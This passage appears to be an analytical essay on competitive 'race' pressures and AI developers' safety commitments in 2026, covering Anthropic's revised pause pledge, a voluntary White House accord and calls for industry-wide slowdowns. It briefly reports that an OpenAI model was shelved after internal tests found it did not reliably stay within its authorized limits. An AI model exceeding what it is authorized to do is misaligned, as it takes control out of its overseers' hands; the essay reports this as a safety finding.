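Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

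This is close to the race model's prediction that a developer that knows its rivals' capabilities will base its caution on the size of its lead. The change can be defended on the grounds that a pause by Anthropic alone might make a disaster more likely if a less careful company took over the lead. But every developer can use the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody pauses in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in the model.

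Anthropic acknowledges the same pressure in its listing documents, warning that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence on the other side. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that always put the race first would not have shelved a model while its rivals kept releasing theirs. But OpenAI had just been through a summer of incidents and investigations, so another accident would have been unusually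 damaging. The decision may therefore show that developers respond to what they stand to lose, not that they are unaffected by competition.

It does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much with investors. The November valuation was below the company's target, but the press attributed the shortfall to a fall in AI shares and worries about spending on data centers. The valuation was still almost 50 percent above March's $852 billion.

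Developers could escape the race if they all slowed down together. Amodei (2026) proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. He called for outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman said OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI. A few days later, Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

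In the race model, an agreement works only if each team can tell whether the others are keeping it. Evaluators inside the companies could help, provided they report on safety without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind each company is. An agreement to slow down might also break competition law, and Weil suggests that developers may need an exemption.

The White House accord of September 29 is weaker than Amodei's proposal. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and days before signing it, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes." Some of its commitments add little. Anthropic's board already had a safety and risk committee when the company filed to go public in October, according to KSL's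 *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The strongest promise since then came on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, makes no exception for a rival that is catching up. The founders have enough votes to resist shareholders who want faster releases. But no outsider can enforce the promise, and Anthropic had weakened its previous one less than nine months earlier.
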